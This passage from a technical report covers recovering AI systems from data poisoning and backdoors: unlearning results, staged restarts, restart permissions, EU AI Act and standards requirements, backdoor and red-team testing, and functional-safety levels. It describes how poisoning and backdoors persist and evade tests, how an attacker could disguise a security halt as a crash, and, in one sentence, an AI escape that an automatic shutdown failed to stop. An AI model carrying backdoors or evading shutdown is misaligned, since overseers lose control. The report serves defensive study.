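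Developers who split their data into groups and train a separate voting model on each may be able to retrain only some of the models. If one of 50 models was trained on poisoned data, replacing it takes about a fiftieth of the work of replacing them all. But Levine and Feizi assigned images to groups without regard to their source, so a dishonest supplier's images would end up in nearly every group.

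### How well unlearning works

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a model on poisoned data, then gave each method the exact list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. They compared the result with a model retrained without the poison. The tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

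One attack was meant to make the image classifier worse in general. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images after 10 passes through the data instead of the original 100.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a student model against a teacher | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
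| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining the whole model without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, further training on clean data recovered about 17 of the nearly 20 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack, so the paper's title is slightly too negative for this attack. The last three unlearning methods in the table left the model less accurate than no treatment, and reversing the training steps lowered its accuracy to that of random guessing among the ten categories.

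Hidden attacks were harder to undo. Further training on clean data typically failed to remove targeted poison, although the model's general accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained one. This is the most worrying result for an operator because the repaired model can pass ordinary tests and still do what the attacker wanted. Success also depended on the task, since reversing the training steps reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. No method worked against every attack.

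Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a test for leftover traces. They added random noise to some training images, kept a record of the noise, and later measured how closely the model's behaviour matched it:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|)

Here ξ is the noise added to one image and ε is its standard deviation. The vector g lists how the model's loss changes with each pixel of the clean image, |g| is its length, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the model has no trace of the noise, the scores average zero. Training on the noisy images raises the average above zero, and perfect unlearning would bring it back to zero. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to work on a common older test, which checks whether the model's loss on an example is suspiciously low, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the examples.

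The researchers offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. Poisoned examples also move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect. Similarly, in the alarm system described earlier, extra normal readings could not undo the effect of the false ones.

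Later results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on the same kind of classifier and photographs, again assuming that the owner has identified the poison. Most methods neutralised a backdoor, but several failed when the attacker had given training images false labels. One of these came from *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which had reported good recovery with up to half of the examples poisoned. In the *MUBox* tests, it could not keep the model accurate when the number of false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, a tenth of the data. The two papers used different networks, so a method that works for one model may need retesting on another. The attacks also differed, as Pawelczyk and colleagues made small changes to the images and left the labels alone, which may be harder to undo than a conspicuous trigger.

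Other researchers have studied the more realistic case in which investigators know of only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster modified the SSD method, which weakens the weights that matter most to the poisoned examples, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. *Delta-Influence* (2024) first looks for the rest of the poison with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given answer. This could also help with retraining, which also depends on finding the poison.

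An attacker can also target the repair. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data designed to push an unlearning method's estimated error above its permitted limit. This forces full retraining, which the operator was trying to avoid.

For now, an operator with a clean checkpoint has little reason to rely on unlearning. It may be useful while a new model trains, provided the operator restricts what the repaired model can do.

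### Testing and returning in stages

Testers should confirm that the restored model no longer shows the planted behaviour, using the real trigger if investigators have found it. They should run the same tests on the poisoned version, because tests that fail to detect the behaviour there can't show that the restored model is free of it. They should also retest the backup controller and the halt mechanism, since the attacker may have gained access to them.

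The first stage of the return has to last long enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the restored model still gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n requests is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n

which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 requests. If the service normally handles 100 requests a second and the operator sends 1 per cent of them to the restored model, this takes a little over eight hours, during which users receive about three dangerous answers. At full traffic they would receive about 300 in the same time. Somebody also has to recognise the dangerous answers, so for a medical or industrial system, a person might have to approve every answer at this stage.

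The calculation applies to faults that appear at random. If the attacker controls the trigger, 30,000 clean answers are weak evidence that no backdoor remains. Most of the assurance then has to come from choosing the checkpoint carefully and excluding suspect data.

### Permission to restart

Machine builders have long had to guard against unexpected restarts. Under the European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, an emergency stop must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting", so someone must then start the machine with a separate action. The person who releases the button may not be able to see a colleague reaching into the other end of the machine. The regulation therefore requires at least one of three protections: operators can check from the controls that nobody is in danger,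 the machine can't start while someone is, or a warning gives people time to get clear.

A model service could follow the same rule by having three states: halted, ready and running. Lifting the halt would move the service only to "ready", where staff could load and test the model but it couldn't answer users or operate tools. A named person would start the service with a separate command after it had confirmed that the weights, code and configuration matched the approved version.

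Systems such as Kubernetes automatically restart programs that have stopped, so the operator has to override them to keep an AI system halted. Online services also keep unfinished work in a queue, so an agent halted halfway through a series of payments might resume them when it restarts, still following an attacker's injected instruction. The operator should pause the queue, discard anything suspicious and make agents ask again for permission to act.

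The machinery regulation lets machines in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. The equivalent for a model service would be to restart by itself after an ordinary crash but not after a security halt. The software has to record which of the two occurred, and neither the model nor an intruder can be able to change that record. Otherwise an attacker could make a security halt look like a crash.

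The regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software. They must be able to log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. A useful restart record for a model would contain the hash of its weights, the dataset version, the test results, any remaining doubts and the name of the person who approved the restart. That person should use credentials issued after the attack, because an intruder with an old password could approve a poisoned version.

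### Restarting as a defence

Some control systems are designed to restart their computers repeatedly, without waiting for signs of an attack. Abdi, Chen and colleagues described such a design in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), which *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) cites along with other designs based on frequent resets. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) explains that the approach relies on the inertia of physical systems, which means an intruder who takes over the controller needs time to cause damage. If the controller restarts from a trusted copy before that time is up, the plant stays safe.

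After each restart, trusted software runs for a short time with outside connections closed. It checks the state of the plant, works out how long the ordinary software can safely run, and sets a separate timer that the ordinary software can't change. When the timer runs out, the computer restarts whatever it is doing. The condition is

running time + restart time + time to regain control ≤ distance to the limit / fastest possible change

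Suppose, with invented figures, that a water tank overflows at 4 metres and the level is now 3 metres. With the inlet fully open, it can rise by at most half a centimetre a second, so an attacker needs 200 seconds to make the tank overflow. If a restart takes 30 seconds and shutting the inlet takes another 20, the ordinary software can run for

200 − 30 − 20 = 150 seconds

between restarts. The controller then spends 30 of every 180 seconds restarting, a sixth of its time. If the level is already 3.8 metres, only 40 seconds remain before an overflow, less than the 50 needed to restart and shut the inlet. The trusted software then has to lower the level before it hands over.

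The method suits slow processes and small controllers. If the computer takes four minutes to load a large model, this tank has no safe running time left. The designer could still run the model on another machine and use a small, frequently restarted controller to check the model's commands.

Restarting removes an intruder's program from memory. If the computer reloads the weights from a clean file, restarting also undoes changes made only to the weights in memory, as in the attacks on graphics cards. It does not fix an altered file or a model that learned from poisoned data, because the computer reloads the same bad weights each time. The tank still won't overflow, since the calculation assumes the worst possible commands between restarts. But a poisoned model could keep giving bad commands within those limits, such as ones that waste water or wear out the pump, until someone replaces its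 weights.

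## What do AI security laws and standards require, and how is compliance tested?

The rules for AI systems are newer and much less specific than EU machinery law, which sets out how a machine may restart after an emergency stop. The main binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, whose security requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Until then, operators mostly have to rely on general cybersecurity law and voluntary standards.

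### What the AI Act requires

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that keep a water supply safe or form part of certain medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, whether deliberate or not. Providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name) must make the system as resilient as possible, and may do so through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe is therefore optional, and a provider could leave out a backup controller if it can show that the system is robust enough without one.

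For cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance. The provider must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning
- evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The words "where appropriate" let a provider omit measures that would achieve little. For example, a model trained only on a factory's own sensor readings doesn't need protection against poisoned web pages. But a provider could also use the phrase to justify omitting a useful measure because it is expensive, and it can't be sure in advance that the authorities would agree.

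Article 15's wording doesn't clearly cover two kinds of attack. It doesn't mention prompt injection, although an injected instruction is arguably an input designed to make the model err. It is also unclear whether a contractor who poisons the data they are paid to label counts as an unauthorised third party.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. This is better than requiring only an off switch, because some machines are dangerous without power.

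However, Article 14 relies on a person acting in time. In the earlier water plant example, overdosed water reached customers after 60 seconds, and a shutdown that needed a person's approval took 65. A stop button there could satisfy Article 14 without preventing the harm. The plant needs an automatic controller, which is only an option under Article 15.

The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act has no detailed rules for restarting the system. Providers that break the requirements risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

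### Which systems are covered, and when

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, one reason was that the necessary technical standards weren't ready.

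Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new regulation. The date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists EU laws on particular products. Some familiar examples would fall into these groups:

| System | Category | When Articles 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model that controls chlorine in a public water supply | Probably Annex III, as a safety component of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
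| Model in a medical device that needs outside approval | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Sign reader in a car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Model that controls an industrial robot | Annex I, Section B, since July 2026 | Not directly |
| Large language model offered for general use | General-purpose model | Not to the model itself |

The omission of the sign reader is surprising. The EU intends to set requirements for Section B products through the laws that already govern them. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Carmakers therefore have to look to vehicle law for the details. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B as well.

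The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them against attacks and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. If a company builds a high-risk system on such a model, Articles 14 and 15 apply to that system.

Older systems are largely exempt. If a private water company installs a high-risk system in November 2027, the new requirements apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing poisoned weights with a clean version would presumably not count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

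The 2026 regulation amended the AI Act so that providers can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. This spares companies a duplicate assessment, but they still have to show in their Cyber Resilience Act declaration that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The standards for that law are also new, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

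### The draft European standard

"Appropriate level" is too vague for an engineer to test, so the EU relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the law. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity listed separately.

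In May 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, which is meant to support only the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. Backup plans and stop buttons belong in the standards on robustness and human oversight, so a company that wants to shut its system down safely after an attack will need several standards.

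The draft first has the provider identify the system's vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. Its clause on measures then takes each attack that Article 15 names and has a heading for each of the five kinds of measure. The examples below come from earlier sections and show what each heading could cover:

| Measure | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
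| Prevent | Check suppliers and filter the data | Accept only signed models from known sources | Train the model on altered inputs |
| Detect | Audit the trained model | Compare the model with its original | Compare the camera with radar |
| Respond | Switch to a simple controller | Withdraw the model from service | Slow the car down |
| Resolve | Retrain without the suspect data | Restore a clean copy | Retrain the model or replace a sensor |
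| Control | Physically limit the pump | Run the agent in a sandbox | Limit the car's speed independently |

CEN and CENELEC define "control", the least obvious of the five, as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable risk. Such measures, like the limit on the pump, also help against an undiscovered backdoor.

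The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than this report has so far, including poisoned documents that a model retrieves while in use. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. But it covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page at most, without separate headings for topics such as prevention and detection. This is brief, given that prompt injection still works against the strongest models when the attacker is persistent.

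CEN and CENELEC acknowledge in the draft's introduction that not all cybersecurity risks can be eliminated and that the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. A provider may also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. Both positions are realistic because few defences have been proved, but much will depend on how strictly assessors judge the justifications.

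The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so a provider could follow the draft and still be vulnerable to many of the infrastructure attacks described earlier, such as a malicious software package or an intruder in a server's management processor. Other laws cover part of this gap. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive requires many operators in sectors such as energy and drinking water to manage backups and plan for disaster recovery.

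prEN 18282 is not yet in force. The formal consultation, known as the enquiry, began on 7 May 2026. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. In its October briefing, the European Parliament counted only one finished harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and described the rest as still under development. The Commission announced the Official Journal's citation of that standard on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

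The enquiry may have less influence than usual on the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if an enquiry is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Companies get a text to work with sooner, but any serious gap that experts found in the draft last summer may remain until the second edition.

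### What ETSI's standard requires and what it only recommends

A company that wants a finished AI security standard now can use EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 13 principles as the UK government's Code of Practice, covering the life of a system from design to disposal. Following it doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

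In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company can claim to conform to EN 304 223 if it meets every applicable "shall", even if it ignores every "should". The difference matters a great deal for recovery:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan; adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Ensure that a known good state can be restored |
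| Public training data | Record how the developer obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the source, such as the page's web address, and the date and time |
| Model components given to others | Publish cryptographic hashes | None |
| Testing | Test everything before release, and test again before deployment | Use independent security testers; treat a major update as a new model |
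| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of poisoning and other attacks |

The text doesn't specify how long to keep backups, which leaves a gap in its recovery requirements. The company in the previous section kept weekly checkpoints for six weeks and discovered poison eight weeks after it had entered the data. It could have written a recovery plan that mentions poisoning and tested it by restoring last week's checkpoint. On paper it would probably conform, yet it would have no clean checkpoint to restore. A strict assessor might object that a plan with such short retention doesn't really account for poisoning.

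The word "should" is defensible here because nobody can be certain that an old checkpoint is clean, so an absolute duty to restore a known good state might be impossible to meet. But ETSI could have required steps that operators can certainly take, such as keeping backups for a stated period, protecting them from deletion and regularly restoring an old one.

The rule on public data has a similar weakness, because it only recommends recording addresses and dates. ETSI explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that a record of addresses and dates lets them check whether a reported attack affected their data. But a developer who records only "a public web archive, used for initial training" has arguably met the requirement. If somebody then reports that a particular website served poisoned pages in March, the developer can't tell from that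 record whether those pages were collected. The date matters because, as Carlini and colleagues showed, an attacker can buy an expired domain and change what its old addresses serve.

The hash requirement is firmer, because developers must publish hashes for model components they make available to others, so users can check that their copies are authentic. Hashes can expose changes made after release but not poisoning during training.

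EN 304 223 does not require a stop function or a safe state. Its closest provisions require systems to be designed to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and recommend making human oversight possible. An operator of machinery would therefore need other standards for shutdown.

A separate specification, ETSI TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. Assessors will have to interpret broad provisions, such as the requirement to withstand attacks, which doesn't specify an attacker or an acceptable failure rate.

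### American and international guidance

NIST builds on SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use. Each control is a safeguard with blanks for the agency to fill in. One requires the agency to be able to restore a system to a "known state" after a disruption, compromise or failure, within a period it chooses. The catalogue is stronger than ETSI's standard on recovery, because it requires the ability to recover as well as a plan. But if nobody has checked the model, the known state may still be poisoned.

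The catalogue also includes a control for fail-safe procedures, but none of the three standard sets of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, contains it, so an agency has to choose to add it. NIST can add, remove or adjust controls for a particular technology by issuing an overlay. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. An overlay for agents could, for example, state which conditions should stop an agent and what should happen to its unfinished tasks.

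ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. A company can use it to look for threats and countermeasures but can't be certified against it, because it sets no requirements. CEN and CENELEC adapted its definition of data poisoning for prEN 18282 while ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft.

### Laws that require a way to stop

Legislators outside the EU have also considered requiring a shutdown capability. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping both training and every copy of the model under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious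 incidents, but doesn't require a shutdown capability.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing. It also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. An operator may well include a shutdown procedure in the policy, but the law doesn't require one. The bill as first introduced would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control, but the legislature dropped that clause.

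EU rules on algorithmic trading offer a more concrete model. They require investment firms to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. This "kill functionality" must cover orders the algorithm has already placed, so stopping the program alone would not be enough. A rule for AI agents could similarly require the operator to cancel queued payments and end any programs the agent has started.

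### Who checks

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, assess their own compliance with the AI Act. They test the system, write the technical documentation and sign a declaration. Authorities can later demand the documentation and, under some conditions, the training data and source code. For products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant law, which may involve an outside body.

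Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, a maker of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. If the cybersecurity standard is late, manufacturers that could have assessed their own products may have to pay for an outside assessment.

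Self-assessment has some value, since a provider knows its system well and is liable for false statements. But a company under pressure to sell has a reason to choose tests it expects to pass, so it's important to specify the tests.

### Testing resistance to poisoning

prEN 18282 includes a heading for poisoning tests, and the research described earlier suggests how to run one. The tester adds known poison to a copy of the training data, runs the developer's usual checks and trains a model on what remains. The result consists of two numbers: the share of the poison that the checks removed, and the attack success rate in the trained model. The tester should also train a clean model for comparison.

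Repeating a large model's full training would cost too much, so testers will want to use a small model, but this is risky. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with model size, which supports small-scale testing. But in experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived later training far more often in larger models, so a tester who used only the smallest would have badly underestimated the danger.

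The number of attacks tested also limits the conclusion. Suppose a tester plants 20 batches of poison and the developer's checks catch them all. If the true detection rate were 86 per cent, the chance of catching all 20 would be

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

so the test can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that the checks miss about one batch in seven. Even this holds only for poison similar to the test batches.

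When a buyer receives a finished model, the tester has to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, the number of possibilities is

200,000³ = 8 × 10^15

At a million prompts per second, the tester could try every one-token trigger in a fifth of a second, every two-token trigger in about 11 hours, and every three-token trigger in about 250 years. These times assume that one attempt per trigger is enough, but backdoors often fail on a given try and may work only with certain requests. A tester who tries ten million random three-token triggers has about one chance in 800 million of including the right one.

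Tools that work backwards from the model's weights can do much better than random guessing, but they also missed backdoors in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Finding no triggers is therefore useful but weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and assessors should also ask for the data records and the limits on what the model can do.

### Attacking the finished system

In an adversarial test, the tester tries to mislead the system with manipulated input. prEN 18282 has separate headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know, all of which affect the score. The number of attempts also affects the score, so a test report should always include it. For example, Gemini 4 Argon did much worse when attackers had 320 attempts than when they had 150, and a company could honestly report either score.

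A red team has more freedom because its members receive a goal, such as making the water plant overdose its customers, and choose how to reach it. They might alter a sensor reading, plant text in a maintenance manual that the model consults, or steal an administrator's password. This is a good way to find weaknesses that fall between standards because the team, like a real attacker, can exploit both AI and conventional security flaws.

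The result of a red-team test depends on the team's skill, time and access. If a team fails to find a successful attack in two weeks, the test shows only that the system resisted that team for two weeks. Red-teaming requirements should therefore set a minimum effort and let the team see how the defences work. ETSI's recommendation to use independent testers with relevant skills is sensible, because a company's own engineers may share the assumptions that led to a weakness.

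### Testing the stop and the restart

Shutdown and recovery are easier to test than resistance to attack, because a tester can trigger a stop and measure how long the machinery takes to reach a safe state. Testers should do this at the busiest time, and again while the AI server is frozen, to check that the stop doesn't depend on the server. A realistic drill might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the escape in September 2026.

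A restore drill also needs a realistic scenario. Many organisations test their backups by restoring the latest copy, which is the right test for a broken disk. To test recovery from poisoning, the tester should announce that the training data has been bad for, say, ten weeks, then time the staff as they find an older version, verify its hash, rebuild the machine, load the matching configuration and test the model.

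Suppose the staff at the water plant need 2 hours to find the right version, 3 to rebuild the machine and 2.5 to test the model. (These figures are invented.) The total is

2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 hours

but the plant's storage tank lasts only six. The staff have shown that they can restore the model, and the plant would still run out of water. It needs a faster procedure, a larger tank or a reliable way to dose by hand, which the staff should also practise. A written plan is unlikely to reveal this kind of problem.

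### Should the rules contain more numbers?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of poisoned examples that a system must withstand. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) criticise its terms as vague and hard to match to what machine-learning researchers can measure. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against thresholds defined in advance, but the providers choose them. One company could test its system against 100 attempts per task and another could test a similar system against 10,000, and both could declare that they comply.

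The harmonised standard may not change this much. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the draft's testing clause is about three pages long, and the part on acceptance criteria is less than a page. That leaves little room for numerical limits for each kind of attack and system.

The usual reply is that threats change faster than anyone can revise a threshold. The Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, so prEN 18282 will have taken more than three and a half years if it appears in January 2027. By contrast, Lin and colleagues got around error-correcting memory a year after recommending it. A standard that had made this memory the test of adequate protection would soon have given false reassurance. A fixed threshold can also encourage companies to optimise for the test and ignore attacks it doesn't include.

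This is a good argument against writing attack success rates into law, but a weak one against other numerical requirements. The time needed to stop a machine safely or restore a six-month-old checkpoint doesn't depend on the latest attack. Regulators could require operators to set limits for both, based on how quickly harm could occur, and to prove in regular drills that they meet them. They could also set a minimum retention period for backups and data records. For resistance to attacks, they could specify what a test report must state, including the attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts, and update the list of attacks without amending the law.

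## How do these requirements fit safety standards for software in critical systems?

Engineers who build protective systems for chemical plants, railways and machines have worked to numerical limits for decades. Many of their standards derive from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61508 deals mainly with accidents and assumes that people write the software line by line. A water company that installs an AI model has to combine these older rules with newer ones on AI security, which sometimes conflict with them.

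### From a hazard to a number

Under IEC 61508, engineers start by listing the ways the machinery could hurt people, estimating how likely and how serious each one is, and deciding how much risk is tolerable. To reduce a risk, they try a safer design first, then protective devices, and rely on instructions to users only as a last resort. The job a protective device does is called a safety function. In the water plant, one safety function is shutting the outlet when the water contains too much chlorine.

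Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI model would order an overdose by mistake once in 5 years, and that the engineers will tolerate overdosed water reaching customers once in 10,000 years. The cut-off may then fail in at most

5 / 10,000 = 1 in 2,000

of the cases where the plant needs it. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses a probability of failure for functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and an hourly rate for functions that work more often or continuously.

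| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The cut-off therefore has to meet SIL 3. If the company also fits a smaller pump that makes nine out of ten overdoses harmless, the cut-off is allowed to fail 1 time in 200, so SIL 2 is enough.

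### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of similar parts. If the cut-off breaks once in 1,000 years on average and technicians test it every year, a fault stays hidden for about half a year on average. The cut-off is then out of order for about half a year in every 1,000 years, which is the required 1 in 2,000.

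A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a programmer's mistake, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Installing a second copy doesn't help, because the copy contains the same mistake. ISO/IEC TR 5469, adopted unchanged by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes how engineers worried mostly about random failures when safety functions were pure hardware, then turned their attention to systematic ones as software took over. IEC 61508 prescribes methods for writing, reviewing and testing software, rather than requiring developers to predict how often it will fail. These methods become stricter at higher SILs.

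A backdoor resembles a systematic failure, since every copy of the model has it. Tampering with memory is harder to classify. According to TR 5469, researchers have found neural networks fairly insensitive to random memory errors, yet Lin and colleagues ruined image classifiers by flipping a single bit. Both can be true, because random errors mostly hit bits that hardly matter, whereas an attacker can keep trying until a flip hits one that matters.

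### Why not just test for long enough?

Consider a safety function that works continuously and must have fewer than 10^-7 dangerous failures an hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, the test has to be so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a failure:

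e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10^-7 = 3 × 10^7 hours

That is about 3,400 years. A thousand identical systems running in parallel could finish in 3.4 years if none of them fails. One failure raises the total running time needed to about 47 million hours.

The hours count only for the version under test. If a carmaker runs 1,000 cars day and night but retrains the model every month, each version accumulates 730,000 hours, or 2.4 per cent of the required total.

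These failure rates also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so they are of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker. For example, a sign reader might fail only when a particular pattern of marks appears on a sign, and dirt and scratches might produce that pattern once in a billion hours of driving. The sign reader would almost certainly pass the test, but someone who knows the pattern could paint it on a sign at any time.

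The estimate for the water plant has the same weakness, because it is based on one mistaken overdose in 5 years. An attacker who controls the model can order an overdose every hour. Bad water then gets out as soon as the cut-off breaks, which happens after 1,000 years on average instead of 10,000. A tenfold increase in risk is serious, though the plant could probably tolerate it for the few days or weeks until somebody notices the attack. But if the attacker can also disable the cut-off, none of these figures apply.

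### Why learned models fit badly

To prevent systematic failures, developers of conventional safety software write down what the software must do, connect each requirement to a piece of code, and test each piece. A learned model has training data in place of a complete specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on the road. Nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look, and a person in a wheelchair is easy to leave out. The developers can add photographs of wheelchair users, but the extra training may also change how the model handles other people. In conventional safety software, engineers try to keep the measures against different hazards separate so that they can check each one on its own.

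Reviewers can't read the model's logic either, because it consists of millions of weights. Coverage, the share of a program that its tests have exercised, is a standard check on the testing of conventional software, but it is useless for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

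Retraining a network replaces the behaviour that testers examined. It changes most of the weights, so the developer can't easily argue that the system otherwise works as before, as a programmer usually can after correcting one line of code.

These gaps matter for security as well as for accidents. A careful reviewer might notice malicious code in a conventional program because it does something that no requirement calls for. A backdoor in a model is harder to notice because it contradicts no written requirement and the weights that encode it look like all the others.

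The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and TR 5469 notes that some safety standards forbid AI altogether. The committees are reconsidering this, but for now most of the work is going into separate documents on AI.

### Sorting AI by its role

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by class and usage level. The class depends on how well existing safety methods work for the technology. Existing methods are sufficient in Class I, developers can fill the gaps with additional methods in Class II, and nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk enough in Class III. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III. The usage level depends on what the AI does. The examples in the last column are not from TR 5469.

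| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | Decides when to shut the outlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | Looks for faults in the cut-off's sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | Helps engineers design or test the cut-off |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Sets the normal chlorine dose |
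| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | Forecasts next year's electricity bill |

Existing standards are enough for any class of AI at level D. At every other level, ISO and IEC know of no adequate methods for Class III AI.

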